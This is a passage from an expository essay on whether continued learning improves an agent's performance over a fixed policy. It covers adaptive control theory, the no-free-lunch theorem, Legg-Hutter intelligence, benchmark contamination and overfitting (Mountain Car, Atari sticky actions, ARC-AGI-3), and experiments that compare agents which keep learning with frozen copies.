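so the delay has the same effect as shortening its life by d pulls. With T = 10 and p = 0.2, a delay of five pulls reduces the learner's score from 1.2 to 0.2, and a delay of six reduces it to zero.

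### Solved checkers

*Position* argues for learning after release but makes an exception for checkers. Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved the game in 2007 with a program that nobody can beat from the opening position, and *Position* concludes that learning will not improve the program's win rate.

If the score is the result the program can guarantee, learning adds nothing. In this solved game, perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and the program already secures at least that against everyone. But learning could still raise its win rate against fallible human opponents. In many positions several moves preserve the draw, and some of them set traps. A program that noticed which traps a certain opponent falls into could choose among the safe moves accordingly and win more often without risking a loss.

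*Position* states the general condition, which is that a fixed policy is enough when the agent has the capacity to represent what its environment requires. An agent too small to store the best policy may do better by continually adjusting the one it has, even in an environment that never changes.

### Zames's definition of adaptive control

Control engineers faced the same question when they tried to say what makes a controller adaptive. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies an adaptive controller by its structure, which includes an extra loop that adjusts the controller's parameters. In one of its illustrations, the *plant* (the thing under control, such as an engine or a chemical process) changes partway through a run. A controller with constant parameters performs poorly from then on, while an adaptive one recovers after a while. The textbook also warns that an adaptive controller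 requires prior knowledge. Its designer has to assume that, for every possible version of the plant, some setting of the parameters gives the required performance.

George Zames, a control theorist at McGill University, wanted a definition of adaptation that didn't depend on what was inside the controller. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (Mitter and Tannenbaum, 1998), his approach was to work out the best performance that feedback can achieve with the knowledge available beforehand. If identifying the plant during operation allows better performance, the improvement is due to adaptation. Zames's overview *Adaptive control* (2000) makes the definition independent of internal structure, of whether any parameters vary, and even of whether there is feedback.

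Zames's doctoral student Le Yi Wang worked out the idea in detail in *Normed Double Algebras, Local and Global Optimization, and Slow H∞ Adaptation* (1989). Wang calls a controller *robust* if its design uses only the information available at the start, and *adaptive* if it uses information acquired later. A controller that outperforms the best robust one must therefore be adaptive.

Wang's example is a narrow-band disturbance, like a hum, whose pitch is known only to lie within some range. A robust controller always has to suppress disturbances across the whole range. As measurements narrow the range, an adaptive controller can concentrate on the frequencies that remain. In the limit where everything changes slowly, the disturbance that gets through shrinks by a constant factor for each unit by which the range narrows. If the measurements don't narrow the range, the adaptive controller has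 no advantage.

This comparison leaves out any loss from taking the measurements, because Wang deliberately set aside how the controller gets its information. In the two-arm problem, that would mean judging the learner only on the nine pulls after its test. On those pulls it never does worse than always pulling A, and it does better whenever B is good, though it can do worse over all ten. The theory that Zames founded also uses worst-case performance instead of an average over cases. By that standard, trying B is not justified for any p below 1, because the learner's worst total is −1, while always pulling A gives 0 at worst.

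Zames hoped that a tester could tell from outside, by measuring performance, whether a black box adapts. The tester has to measure performance over all the worlds that the builder had to allow for. Otherwise, an agent that blindly pulls B could be tested only in a world where B is good, where it will earn 10 and beat the best robust policy without learning anything. An agent may also learn and still fail to beat the best robust policy, so failing the test doesn't show that it hasn't learned. Zames died in 1997 with the theory unfinished, and Mitter and Tannenbaum described a sharp definition of learning and adaptation as a major open problem.

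French and Megretski (2004), in *Open problems in adaptive control*, use two simple plants to show how much the case for adaptive control depends on what the controller has to achieve. In one, a quantity y changes continuously at the rate θy + u, where θ is unknown and u is the control. If the controller applies u = −ky, the rate becomes (θ − k)y, and y decays to zero whenever k is greater than θ. A builder who knows that θ is at most 5 can therefore guarantee stability by setting k to 6. French and Megretski conclude that better performance is the only possible reason to use adaptive control on this plant.

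The other plant moves in steps, from y to θy + u. Under the same controller, each step takes y to (θ − k)y, so y shrinks to zero only if k is within 1 of θ. If θ might be 0 or 5, no fixed gain k works for both. French and Megretski note that adaptive controllers can stabilise this plant where linear ones cannot.

Even for the continuous plant, k = 6 wastes control effort if θ turns out to be −1, because y would have died away without control. French (2002), in *An Analytical Comparison Between the Nonsingular Quadratic Performance of Robust and Adaptive Backstepping Designs*, compared designs on both control effort and output error. The adaptive design performed better than the robust one when the actual uncertainty was high enough and the bound known beforehand was cautious enough. With a tight bound, a robust design needs less control effort, so there is less to gain from adaptation.

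A weaker test is to turn adaptation on and see whether the error falls. Tang, Ortega and Praly (1989) derived conditions under which the error falls when a controller is tuned by their method as it runs. The test compares the adapting controller only with a copy frozen at its starting settings.

Raginsky (2010), in *Divergence-Based Characterization of Fundamental Limitations of Adaptive Dynamical Systems*, put numbers on another of Zames's principles, that acquiring information takes time. Suppose the plant is one of N clearly different candidates. Let q be the probability of identifying the right one in the least favourable case, and I the total information, in bits, that the observations carry about which it is. Raginsky's inequality then reads

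q log₂ N ≤ I + 1

With 1,024 candidates and at most a tenth of a bit of information per step, an agent needs at least 80 steps to identify the plant with q = 0.9. Over a lifetime of 50 steps, q cannot exceed 0.6, whatever the learning rule. These limits on identification do not limit the score in the same way, because an agent may need only a rough idea of the plant to choose a better action. In the two-arm problem, a single pull is enough to improve the choice.

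### The adaptivity gap

Researchers in optimisation usually measure the benefit of adaptation as a ratio. In *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem*, Dean, Goemans and Vondrák (2008) define the *adaptivity gap* as the largest ratio, over all instances of the problem, of the best adaptive policy's expected value to the best nonadaptive policy's.

In their problem, somebody puts items one at a time into a knapsack of capacity 1. Each item has a known value and a random size, which becomes known only when the item goes in, and items can't be removed. The process ends when an item overflows the knapsack, and that item earns nothing. A nonadaptive policy fixes the order of the items in advance. An adaptive policy chooses each item based on which items are left and how much room remains.

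Dean and colleagues illustrate this with three items, each worth 1:

| Item | Possible sizes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 or 0.6, equally likely |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 or 0.9, equally likely |

The order 1, 2, 3 earns 1.5 on average. Item 1 always fits, and item 2 fits after it only if item 1 had size 0.2. No other order does better. An adaptive policy also starts with item 1, but then tries item 2 if it fits and item 3 otherwise. It earns 2 in the first case and 1.5 on average in the second. Its overall average is 1.75, which is 7/6 of the nonadaptive result.

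Dean and colleagues prove that the ratio is at most 4 for this problem, so a well-chosen fixed order earns at least a quarter of what the best adaptive policy earns. The proof holds for any distributions of sizes, provided that the builder knows them and the sizes are independent. For a variant named after blackjack, where an overflow forfeits everything, *Adaptivity in the stochastic blackjack knapsack problem* (2014) gives an upper bound of 11.66 on the ratio. *Stochastic Knapsack* (2026) deals with policies that are only partly adaptive.

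Nothing in the knapsack problem requires learning, so the bound of 4 is not a limit on what learning can add. The item sizes are independent and their distributions are known, so the size of one item provides no information about the next. The best adaptive policy is a fixed mapping from the remaining items and capacity to the next item, which makes it a fixed policy in the sense used here. The adaptivity gap measures the benefit of reacting to the current situation, compared with acting without observing it.

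Problems that call for learning may have no such bound. Suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls on 100 arms, one of which gives a reward of 1 on every pull while the others give nothing. If the agent doesn't know which arm is the right one and pulls the same arm every time, it collects 10 on average. A learner that tries the arms in turn until it finds the right one, then stays with it, loses 49.5 pulls on average and collects 950.5, about 95 times as much. With more arms and more pulls, the ratio grows without limit.

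Ratios also depend on where the scale's zero is set. In the two-arm problem with p = 0.2, the best fixed policy scores 0 and the learner 1.2, so the ratio is undefined. Adding 1 to every reward would raise the scores to 10 and 11.2, a ratio of 1.12, but the difference would still be 1.2.

### No free lunch

One well-known result seems to imply that learning is useless on average. David Wolpert and William Macready proved it in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) for algorithms that search a finite set of points for one with a good value. Some of these algorithms use the values found so far to choose the next point, and others follow an order fixed in advance. Take any two algorithms, a₁ and a₂, and let d be a sequence of values that an algorithm might find in its first m evaluations. Then

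Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where each sum runs over every possible function f from points to values. Averaged over all functions, both algorithms are equally likely to find any given sequence, so no measure based on the values found can separate them.

An example with three boxes shows why. Each box contains 0 or 1, all eight ways of filling them are equally likely, and the searcher may open two. Whatever the first box contains, the other two are each equally likely to contain 0 or 1. No rule for choosing the second box can therefore improve the result, and every searcher finds one 1 on average. This is an extreme case of observations that don't help, because the opened boxes provide no information about the unopened ones.

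The theorem depends on every function having equal weight, or at least on a similar symmetry between the points. Suppose the builder knows that boxes 1 and 2 always match and box 3 always differs, so that the only possible fillings are 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1. A searcher that opens box 1 first then knows which other box contains a 1. It finds 1.5 ones on average, while any fixed pair of boxes yields an average of one. The usual reply to the theorem is that real problems also have structure. Neighbouring points tend to have similar values, whereas a function picked at random from all possible functions would look like noise.

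A less familiar reply matters more for agents. Wolpert and Macready count only visits to new points, but an agent that collects rewards can go back to a good one. Give the agent ten openings of the same three boxes, let each opening pay what the box contains, and keep all eight fillings equally likely. Always opening box 1 earns 5 on average. An agent that moves on after a 0 and stays after a 1 earns

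½ × 10 + ¼ × 9 + ⅛ × 8 = 8.25

So learning adds 3.25 even under the uniform distribution, because the agent can remember what was in an opened box, though it still can't predict what is in an unopened one. Where the theorem does apply, even the best hand-made search order performs only as well as random search, so the theorem doesn't favour fixed policies over learning.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

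If the value of adaptation depends on the probabilities of the possible worlds, one might look for probabilities that aren't the builder's personal opinion. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do this in 2007 with a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight w(ν) is typically 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts with these weights as its beliefs, updates them as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

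The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Theorists choose a *universal Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. For many purposes the choice hardly matters. For example, when a system of this kind only predicts a computable sequence, switching machines changes the number of errors by at most a constant.

For agents, Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, given any computable policy, the weights can be chosen to bring its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They point out that this includes a policy of doing nothing. The proof assumes bounded rewards, finite sets of actions and observations, and a discount that makes the sum of future rewards finite.

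The proof starts with any computable policy π and a mixture of all environments under ordinary weights. It adds a special environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The special environment gets a weight of ½ and the original mixture ε/2. Because the two look identical while the agent follows π, its observations never change the probability it gives the special environment, which is 10/11 when ε = 0.1. The expected reward from deviating is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing so.

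Suppose π is the policy of the robot with jammed steering, which turns left at every step. Under suitable weights, π scores within ε of the maximum, so the value of adaptation is at most ε. The two-arm problem has a milder version of this. An agent that starts with p = 0.05 never pulls B in ten pulls, so it gets no evidence that p was too low. A system that only predicts doesn't have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted.

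An even simpler way to rig the measure against AIXI is to give 99% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to show that when all computable environments are possible, no policy can do at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one. A policy can therefore be best in every environment only if something restricts which environments are possible.

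Under ordinary weights, too, an agent can score highly without learning. An agent that uses a table of what AIXI would do in its first k steps, then repeats any fixed action, comes close to AIXI's score because discounting makes later rewards negligible. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, 44 steps are enough to get within 0.01. Like Block's tape, the table would be absurdly large, but Υ doesn't penalise size.

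One objection is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a machine natural. One proposal is to accept only machines that can simulate a standard machine, and be simulated by it, with short programs. This only moves the choice to the standard machine, a point Leike repeats in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The proposal may also exclude few machines. With ε at one in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the original machine's programs. The length of the program the original needs to simulate the rigged machine depends mainly on the complexity of π, which is low for a policy such as "always turn left".

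Leike and Hutter's result also has limits. If the agent cares only about the next reward, no threat about the future can influence it. AIXI also succeeds at predicting sequences. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that maximizes expected reward and looks ever further ahead eventually performs optimally despite its initial beliefs.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its beliefs, as an agent called BayesExp does. In every computable environment, BayesExp's average shortfall from the best it could still achieve tends to zero, whichever machine defines the weights. This standard counts only what the agent can still achieve, so an agent can also meet it by entering a trap where rewards are permanently low and the best remaining policy is easy to find. BayesExp also has to take actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

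## How benchmark scores mix learning with the designer's knowledge

Legg and Hutter's measure requires a weight for every computable environment. Anyone who builds a benchmark also chooses weights, but for fewer environments, and reinforcement learning researchers have often put all the weight on a single well-known one.

Mountain Car is a standard example. A car with a weak engine sits in a valley and must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. It gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the top. Researchers have known the best policy for years. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) imagined someone entering that policy in a comparison as a "learning algorithm" that follows it from the first episode and never changes it. This entry would have zero regret by Kaelbling's standard, and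 no competitor could beat it. An algorithm that actually learned would lose reward while finding out how to climb.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), accept that results on Mountain Car can still be evidence of real learning if researchers make an honest effort to ignore what they know about the task. But that knowledge also affects how they choose the learning rate, the starting values and the encoding of the car's position, often without their noticing. A new algorithm's record score may therefore reflect its designer's knowledge of Mountain Car rather than better learning.

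### Overfitting to data and to environments

In *data overfitting*, the more familiar problem, a program learns a function, such as a rule for classifying photographs, that fits the sample data so closely that it fails on new data from the same source. In *environment overfitting*, the learning algorithm itself is too specialised. It does well in the environment where its designer tested it but badly in others it was meant for.

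Whiteson and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is especially prone to environment overfitting. Designers usually have a simulator and can try as many settings as they like, so they may have little left to learn about the environment by the time of the test. Whiteson and colleagues are less concerned about data overfitting, because the same simulator can produce fresh data for every evaluation.

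That was too optimistic for agents built on large neural networks. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a limited number of random seeds, which fix a simulator's starting conditions, and tested them on 100 others. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-link arm, agents trained on very few seeds did worse on new ones, but training on about ten closed the gap. When the task was to throw a ball into the correct one of five boxes, a gap remained even with 100 training seeds. A simulator's unlimited data therefore helps only if the designer trains the agent on enough different seeds.

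Specialising is sometimes acceptable. A helicopter controller doesn't need to play backgammon well. Whiteson and colleagues use the term *fitting* for customising an algorithm to its target distribution, meaning the environments it is meant to handle, at the expense of all others. Overfitting is customising it to the test at the expense of the target distribution. Where the no-free-lunch theorem applies, fitting may be the only way to do better than average. If the target is one environment that the designer fully understands, adaptation has no value. Chance events may still occur there, but more experience would not make them easier to predict.

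### Generalized environments

Whiteson and colleagues propose drawing each test environment from a distribution. A *generalized environment* is a pair

G = ⟨Θ, μ⟩

where Θ is a set of environments and μ gives the probability of each. In the helicopter event of the Reinforcement Learning Competition, for example, an agent had to hover near a fixed point, and the wind was different in every trial. A designer could know everything about helicopters and still not know which wind was coming.

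In the *open* version of the method, the designer knows G and can sample from it freely while tuning the agent. The evaluator then tests the agent on new environments drawn from G. Anybody can repeat such a test years later, which makes it suitable for tracking progress. But G may be a poor model of the real target. For example, if nobody has good records of the wind, an agent can do well under the organisers' guess about it and still fail outdoors.

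In the *secret* version, the designer doesn't know G but gets a fixed set of sample environments for tuning. A trusted third party then tests the agent on other environments, where an agent that suits only the samples will do badly. Keeping G secret is feasible for a single competition but probably not for comparisons over many years.

The *meta-generalized* version avoids secrecy by making G itself uncertain. At the start of each meta-trial, the evaluator draws one generalized environment from a known distribution over several, then gives the agent a series of environments from it. The two-arm problem shows how this differs from using a broader G. Suppose B is good 90% of the time in half of the meta-trials and 10% of the time in the rest. B is then good half the time overall, but if it was good in the first problem of a meta-trial, the chance that it is good in the next is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1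 × 0.1 = 0.82, so what the agent learns in one problem can help in the next. Whiteson and colleagues warn that this version could require too many trials to be practical.

### The tile-coding experiment

To show what their method can detect, Whiteson and colleagues tested an improvement to *tile coding*, which divides the range of each sensor reading into cells and learns values for the cells. Ordinary tile coding requires the range to be specified in advance. If the range is too wide, most of the cells cover readings that never occur, and the rest are too coarse. The new version starts with cells that cover the readings received so far and stretches them whenever a reading falls outside, keeping what it has already learned.

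They compared this adaptive version with two others. A baseline used one fixed range wide enough for every environment, while a "cheater" received the exact range for each environment. The environments were variations on Mountain Car, Acrobot and a navigation task called Puddle World, with random noise, different starting conditions and mathematically distorted sensor readings, so the ranges varied widely. For each version, the experimenters tried 3,024 combinations of settings on 25 environments, then ran the best combination on 100 new environments for 70,000 steps each.

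The adaptive version beat the baseline significantly on all three tasks and roughly matched the cheater. It would have had no such advantage on ordinary Mountain Car, because any designer can look up the range and supply it. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the comparison to favour the adaptive version. All three versions also learned their policies during the test, so the experiment measures the benefit of one extra kind of adaptation rather than the benefit of learning over not learning.

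The results also depend on how one combines scores from different environments. The size of the reward in Mountain Car is arbitrary, and if it were −1,000 per step, it would dominate any average. Whiteson and colleagues suggest counting how often one agent beats another in the same environment. When they pooled all three tasks, the settings that gave the adaptive version its best average score did significantly worse by this count than the settings that won the most comparisons.

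### Preparing for a known distribution

Whiteson and colleagues (2009) claim that, except in degenerate cases, no fixed policy will do well across many of the settings in a generalized environment. This is true of policies that respond only to the current input. But they define a policy as a mapping from *sequences* of observations to actions, and a fixed policy of that kind can do very well.

The two-arm problem is a small generalized environment with two members. Before the test begins, a builder can write down the best strategy for it, which is to test B once and then keep the better arm. Similarly, a helicopter controller could use the same fixed formula in every trial to estimate the wind from the first few seconds of drift and correct for it.

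The 2011 paper nearly makes this point. It notes that a generalized environment is equivalent to a single environment with a hidden part, such as the wind, that is set at random at the start. Such an environment has a best history-based policy, which someone who knows G can in principle calculate before the test. This is the same problem as in Mountain Car, but with G in place of the single known environment.

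Whiteson and colleagues would call such an agent fit, not overfit, which is reasonable for their purpose. They wanted to stop designers from benefiting from knowing which environment was coming, and the method does that. Like Zames's test, it can show that an agent uses information from the trial, but not whether the agent does so by changing its policy or by following a fixed rule. The secret version makes preparation harder, but a designer can still guess a broad range of possibilities and prepare for all of them.

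### The Brute and sticky actions

The original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games from the 1970s and 1980s, was deterministic. Each game started in the same state, and the same sequence of joystick movements always produced the same result. An agent could therefore score highly by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen, without any general mapping from perceptions to actions.

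*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes the Brute, an agent built to exploit deterministic games. It stores every history it has been through as a branching tree and follows the best path found so far, occasionally making a random move to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try an action only once at a given point in the tree to know its result. In an earlier evaluation under a different protocol, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

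The remedy was *sticky actions*. At each step, with a probability usually set to 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. A memorised sequence in which the action changes 20 times then has only about a 0.3% chance (0.75²⁰) of running exactly on time. Machado and colleagues trained the Brute with and without sticky actions, along with DQN, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. These are average scores over the last 100 games, after 50 million frames of play:

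| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's score hardly changed. Random starting positions would not have worked as well, because the game is still deterministic after the start and methods like the Brute can still cope. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for this kind of research, adopted sticky actions as its default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent, Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead.

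The Brute scores well because it learned a great deal. It began with nothing and found its sequences by trial and error, so its gain over a copy frozen at the start could be large. But what it learned was useless in any situation it hadn't already been through. The Mountain Car entry learned nothing, yet its policy works from anywhere in the valley.

Sticky actions also don't guard against policies prepared in advance. A network that can already play Asterix from the screen will do well with or without them. To address this, Machado and colleagues recommend choosing an agent's settings on a small group of training games and then testing it on the others. They also want researchers to score agents during learning, because the common practice of saving the best policy found during training and testing it separately can hide a later collapse in performance. In Centipede, one agent scored high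 early and then got much worse, which its best score would not show.

### Tuning over a whole lifetime

Even when an agent must learn everything about its environment, somebody has to choose its *hyperparameters*, the settings that control how it learns, such as how far each experience shifts its weights or how often it tries a random action. DQN has more than 14. Researchers commonly run each combination of settings for the agent's full lifetime, which on Atari may be 200 million frames, and report the result for the best one.

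In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024) object that tuning an agent's settings over its whole lifetime makes no sense if the agent is supposed to cope with an unknown future. The operators of a water treatment plant, for example, can't run it for ten years under every setting and then go back and pick the best. Mesbahi and colleagues propose that the experimenter tune the settings on only the first k percent of the lifetime, then fix them and run the agent for its whole life.

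One test was a game in which a paddle catches falling objects. Every 10,000 steps, the environment swapped two entries in the agent's observations. The lifetime was 10 million steps, so tuning on 1% of it covered 100,000 steps and about ten swaps. DQN tuned this way did well at first, but then its performance collapsed. The same happened in Cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the rules never change. In a third test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk for half its life and then run. When a learner called SAC used settings tuned on the first 1%, its walking improved at a faster rate than with the usual settings, but it learned almost nothing about running.

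The chosen settings suggest why. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the lifetime picked a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it picked 0.0001. Short tuning also tended to favour less exploration. Learning fast and exploring little works best in a short trial but hurts performance later. A designer who tunes over the whole lifetime can see this harm and choose settings that avoid it, so part of the agent's apparent ability to keep adapting comes from the designer's foreknowledge. In the terms that Buchanan and colleagues used, the designer is a learning system on top of the agent's own, and the agent's benchmark score reflects the work of both.

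Several techniques meant to keep networks able to learn helped under 1% tuning, though none worked everywhere. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, worked consistently well in Cart-pole but failed in a larger world where the value of some items kept changing. The later version of the paper, *Position: Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, but that those designed for continual learning outperformed the standard ones when tuning was limited.

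Some of the collapse may come from how the settings were chosen rather than from the algorithms. DQN could do much better in the same environments with other settings, and a short trial was a poor way to find them. But anyone who deploys an agent faces the same difficulty. In Cart-pole, the agents got worse because they kept learning badly, not because they failed to keep up with change, since nothing in that environment changed.

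### Chollet's measure and ARC-AGI

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that benchmarks should measure how efficiently a system acquires a new skill from limited experience of the task. He argued against treating skill itself as a sign of intelligence, because a program can become superhuman at Go through an enormous amount of practice. By Chollet's standard, the Mountain Car entry has no intelligence despite its skill.

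Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* (2026), which examines what high scores on these puzzles mean, points out that "skill acquisition" here means working out a rule within a single puzzle, not learning over a long period. A model can therefore do it while all its weights stay fixed.

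Developers can prepare a model for the test even though each puzzle is different and the official test set is private. The puzzles all come in one format and a computer can check the answers, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that check out, and train on them until there is little left to work out during the test. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) believes that this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given grids of bare numbers and no mention of ARC, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which matches the benchmark's colour code. That shows the model had seen ARC material, but not how much of its score depended on it.

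### ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. It gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public who had never seen it, and kept only games that at least two of them finished.

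The score depends on the number of actions. If a strong but not exceptional human player completed a level in h actions and the AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is

(h/a)²

apart from a cap on the credit for beating the human. A system that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight, since they require the player to combine what earlier levels taught.

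Action efficiency differs from learning efficiency, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's competition, equates them. A player uses some actions to find out how the game works and others to win it, and one that knew the game beforehand would need only the second kind. The lamp robot with a correct built-in table would get a perfect score on a test that counts actions. Such a test measures learning only to the extent that the games are new to the player.

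The foundation has worked hard to make the games new. It treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Only 25 games are public. Another 110 are private and deliberately different from the public ones, much like the secret version of a generalized environment. To show why scores on the public games mean nothing, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves, as the Brute would.

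It also found that help from designers does not carry over well to other games. A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers built while looking at a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best leading model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that lets a model keep notes, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the standard harness in the December 4 results, with 81.2%. GPT-6.2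 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

The main criticism of the benchmark is about these gaps, because the surrounding software can change a score as much as the choice of model can. The adapter contains no hints about the games, so this problem differs from that of the hand-built harness. A model that loses its earlier reasoning between moves may have to work out the same rule again, and its low score then partly reflects forgetting. Freezing a robot's short-term memory along with its policy is a similar mistake. The human players kept their memories throughout, so the adapter scores are arguably fairer for comparing models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

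*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues more broadly that correct answers, written reasoning and efficiency are not enough to show that a system reasons adaptively. It treats ARC-AGI-3's action count as one diagnostic among several, and also considers whether an agent revises its ideas in response to new evidence.

The rise from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months makes this more pressing. Developers produced that improvement before the test began, by building better models. The models must still have worked out a good deal during play, because the test games were private and came without instructions, and ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra write down the rules of unfamiliar games in its own shorthand. But training could have made the models better at investigating any new game, or it could have taught them many game mechanics to recognise, and either would reduce the number of actions needed.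 One way to tell these apart is to keep a game's appearance and change what its actions do, as with the rewired lamp robots. A model that relied mainly on recognition should then need many more actions than before, relative to people playing the same altered game.

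## Experiments that compare agents that keep learning with agents that stop

The most direct way to measure how much learning adds to an agent's score is to run the agent twice, once with its learning rule on and once with it off. Because both runs include the same built-in knowledge, that knowledge can't explain a difference between their scores unless the designer tuned the agent's settings to suit one of the runs.

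### What to hold equal

Both runs should start from the same policy and give the agent the same sensors, short-term memory and time to choose each action. The experimenter can also reuse a simulator's random seed so that chance events come in the same order. The runs will still diverge because an agent's actions affect what happens to it next, so experimenters average over many runs.

Exploration is harder to equalise. A learner has to try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, or it may never discover that it was wrong about them. A frozen agent loses as much reward by trying such actions but can't use what they reveal, so the comparison favours the learner if both agents explore. If only the learner explores, the runs differ in more than the learning rule.

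Experimenters also stop an agent's learning in different ways. Some halt the updates at a chosen moment, and some shrink them gradually to zero. Others instead compare the agent that keeps learning with the best solution that an agent with shrinking updates could eventually reach.

### Ten hidden tasks

Abel and colleagues illustrated their definition of continual reinforcement learning with a small grid that has ten versions, each with its own walls, rewards and best policy. At every step, the environment switches version with probability 0.001, or about once every 1,000 steps. The agent can see where it is but not which version is active.

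Both agents in the experiment used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(o, a) of the future reward from taking action a after observation o. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α × (target − Q(o, a))

One agent kept the step size α at 0.1, so each new experience replaced a tenth of the old estimate. After seven more updates to the same estimate, an experience kept just under half its original weight (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The other agent gradually reduced α to zero, and its estimates stopped changing. Both acted at random 15% of the time. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned a higher average reward, a result that Abel and colleagues call "unsurprising".

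The comparison agent is a learner that gradually stops learning, not a frozen copy of the other agent. When it stops, its estimates may mix experience from several versions of the grid, and a policy based on that mixture needn't be good in any of them. It also keeps exploring after it can no longer learn. The experiment therefore shows that continuing to learn works better than stopping in this way, but leaves open whether it works better than the best fixed policy. The basis contained only policies that respond to the current observation. A fixed policy with a memory and ten stored maps could identify the active version after bumping into a wall or two and then follow the best route, while the Q-learner has to relearn its route after every switch.

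### The rusting pendulum

An experiment in the appendix to *Position* comes closer to the on-off design. An agent applies torque to a rod hinged at one end and is penalized less the more upright and steady the rod is. It learns with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that bases its updates on the actions the agent actually takes. Every 30,000 steps, the experimenters copied the learner's policy and ran the copy without updates. They did this in 30 runs of 250,000 steps each, with no resets.

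On an ordinary pendulum, which serves as a useful control, the frozen copies matched the learner once it had converged and had nothing left to learn. The experimenters then used the same learner and freezing method on a pendulum whose hinge friction grew with roughly the square of time, as if the hinge were rusting. Copies made while the hinge still moved freely had never learned to use larger torques, and they got worse as friction increased, while the learner stayed close to optimal. The experimenters did not tune the learning rate, and they note that tuning it might narrow the gap.

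The frozen copies had no way to detect the rust, since a policy that responds only to the rod's current position and speed can't tell a stiff hinge from a free one. But two successive readings are enough. Let v be the rod's speed at one step, v′ its speed at the next, Δt the time between them, b the friction, and F the combined push from gravity and the motor. The simulator computes

v′ = v + (F − bv)Δt

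so whenever the rod is moving,

b = (F − (v′ − v)/Δt) / v

A builder who knew the rod's mass and length could write a fixed rule that calculates the friction at each step and adds torque to cancel it, as far as the motor allows. The experiment shows that the learner did better by continuing to learn than its own earlier policies did, but it doesn't compare the learner with a controller built for a hinge that rusts.

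### Tracking in a world that stays the same

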